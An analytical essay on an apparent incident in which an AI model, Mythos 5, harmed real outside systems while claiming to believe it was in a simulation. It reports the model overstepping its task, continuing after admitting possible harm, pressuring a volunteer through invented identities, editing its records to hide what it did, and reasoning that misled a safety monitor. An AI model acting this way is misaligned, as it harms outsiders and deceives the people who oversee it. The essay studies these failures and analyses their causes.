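A sincere belief that the systems were probably simulated would not necessarily have justified the attacks. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic asked the model for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5 percent. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to at most 1 or 2 percent. In 56 percent of similar exchanges, the model first admitted a possible harm and then claimed that there was no risk. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent.

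Suppose the intended goal gives finishing the exercise a value of 10 and attacking a real outsider a value of −1,000. The model can also check whether the system is real, which always gives the right answer but subtracts 1 from the total. If p is the probability that the system is real, going ahead without checking has an expected value of 10 − 1,000p. Checking first has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 1, because the model then goes ahead only if the system is simulated.

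| Probability that the system is real | Go ahead | Stop | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **9.5** | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0 | **8.95** |
| 5% | −40 | 0 | **8.5** |

With these values, going ahead without checking is best only if p is below about 0.1 percent. A model that prefers going ahead to stopping when p is 5 percent must consider the harm less than 20 times as important as finishing the exercise. Its action would be a goal failure even if its belief were sincere and well founded.

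However, the 5 percent answer is weak evidence about Mythos 5's goal, because the question may have prompted the model to make up the number. The model also wrote that its next step, registering an account, was not itself harmful, and that it would stop if it met an identity check that looked real.

### How a goal can bend a belief

Suppose the courier wants to deliver the parcel but would also like to pass the charger in the west. It reads eight notices, five pointing east and three pointing west, each with a four-in-five chance of being correct. A fair reader multiplies the odds on "east" by 4 for each eastern notice and divides them by 4 for each western one, which gives 16 to 1 in favour of east. This courier gives each eastern notice half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies by 2 instead of 4. Its odds on "east" are 2⁵ / 4³, or 1 to 2, and it goes west.

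The courier believes that west is the better direction for a delivery. A researcher who decoded that belief perfectly would diagnose a belief failure and might give the courier more notices. But if five in eight of the new notices also pointed east, the courier would become more confident in the wrong door. The repair has to change how the courier weighs evidence, or remove its reason for weighing it that way.

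One of Anthropic's training experiments suggests that something similar happened in Claude. Some training exercises give the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. The researchers trained a version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of these exercises and of exercises that teach appropriate boundaries. In simulated tests, another model rated how biased its reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 10. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Teaching a model when to give up may therefore make it read evidence more fairly. But the exercises could also have made the model more careful in general, and the score covered excuses for breaking rules as well as misread evidence.

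In reruns, Anthropic also told the research model that it could end a broken task without a penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model did so every time, within four turns of finding that its target was down.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of wanting to finish. Researchers could isolate it by showing a model the same history and clues twice, once with the task unfinished and once with a message that it had already succeeded. If the model called the systems real more often after succeeding, the wish to finish would be the likely cause of the difference.

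### Culpable ignorance

Philosophers have long argued that a sincere belief can be a poor excuse. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship but talks himself out of them and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and Clifford holds the owner responsible for the deaths because he had no right to believe, on the evidence he had, that the ship was safe. Clifford thinks the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived.

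Someone can also be to blame for their ignorance without wanting to believe something false. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith discusses a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know about the danger because he hasn't kept up with the medical journals. Smith calls this failure to keep up a "benighting act" and asks whether the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury or only for neglecting the journals.

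In the Mythos 5 transcript, the closest thing to a benighting act came more than 1,300 actions before the model published the package. The model noted that an obstacle on the repository's website seemed like a sign of the real internet. It then reasoned that publishing the package on the real repository would be a real attack and unacceptable, but decided that the internet was probably simulated. It never tested that conclusion systematically. A researcher who decoded the model's belief only at the moment of publication would miss when the model adopted it.

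The research model is harder to accuse of neglect, since it spent about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real. It is more like Clifford's shipowner, who considered whether his ship was seaworthy and settled on the convenient answer. When Anthropic later questioned the model about its reasoning, the model admitted at least some bias every time.

### What a system "knows"

In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) classify a harm as misalignment if the AI system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent. They call it a mistake if the system didn't know that its output would lead to the harm.

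They use "know" in a very wide sense. A harm counts as misalignment if it has an intrinsic cause, meaning a factor within the system or its training that the system could in principle predict and that the designers would not endorse. The system need not be able to put this factor into words, as long as a probe could predict it from the activations. An extrinsic cause lies in surroundings that the system couldn't know about, for example when an AI jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the AI, is at a funeral.

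One of Shah and colleagues' scenarios closely resembles the problem with Claude. Developers reward a trading system for profits and penalize it when they catch it trading on inside information. Training might then favour a system that "honestly" believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment because flawed rewards selected for the convenient belief.

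By this definition, Mythos 5's attack was probably misaligned even if its belief was sincere. Its history contained signs that the system was real, and other instances of the same model could recognize them. If the outside systems had been indistinguishable from a simulation, the attack would have been closer to a mistake.

The definition is less useful for choosing a repair. Shah and colleagues group false beliefs and bad goals under "flawed model cognition", so classifying a failure as misalignment doesn't identify which one to correct. They also attribute mistakes to a lack of information or capability, but a lack of capability is itself a fact about the system. A failure caused by a model's inability to keep track of hundreds of clues over a long run could therefore be classified as either misalignment or a mistake.

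### The case for a sincere belief

Mythos 5 may have sincerely believed that it was in a simulation. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, describes it as software that "genuinely believed the whole thing was make-believe". The model had been given a false assurance about the internet, and it mostly stopped when it was unambiguously corrected. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware, in its reasoning, of misleading anyone.

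Claude also had reason to expect simulations because many of its training environments were simulated, so it would usually have been right to assume that an uncertain case was too. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real, which was true of those episodes. A habit formed this way could lead a model to sincerely believe that the real internet was simulated, even if it had no wish to finish the task.

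The evidence of hidden doubts is weak. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's activations in words. The descriptions showed signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, but the tool sometimes invents things. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the researchers presented the question as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. It may have been holding back its doubts, or it may have taken the word "private" as a hint that there was something to confess.

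Smith and colleagues explain why such questions are harder to settle for language models than for animals. Observers can usually assume that an animal wants familiar things, such as food or safety, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the desires and the beliefs are uncertain. A model's beliefs also change easily with its context, so the original model may not have believed what separate instances of Mythos 5 recognized in isolated clues.

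They take a practical view of belief: a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it has that belief helps predict its behaviour. On this view, "Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation" correctly predicts that the model would stop when told plainly that it wasn't. It is worse at predicting that the model would carry on at the same rate after admitting that the target might be real. The belief may have been real but too vague to have a definite probability.

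Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that some of the behaviour depended on neither a belief nor a stable goal. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in its task. It stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The facts and the instruction were the same in both cases, so the model may have continued partly because it had already started, which would be closer to a decision failure.

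Simulated replicas of the incident can't show whether the goal shaped the belief, because whenever a model in them concluded that its surroundings were simulated, it was right. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Evidence from outside Anthropic is still limited. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. METR's separate *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August risk report, so it doesn't independently confirm the September diagnosis.

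The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with Mythos 5 in tests where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, it invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. A false assurance that there was no internet access can't explain this behaviour. But AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought it was in a fictional test.

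Developers can take some precautions without settling what a model believed. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. The model's claims about a simulation had persuaded the monitor too. Anthropic also now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if a model discovers an open connection, which would give it reason to doubt the old wording.
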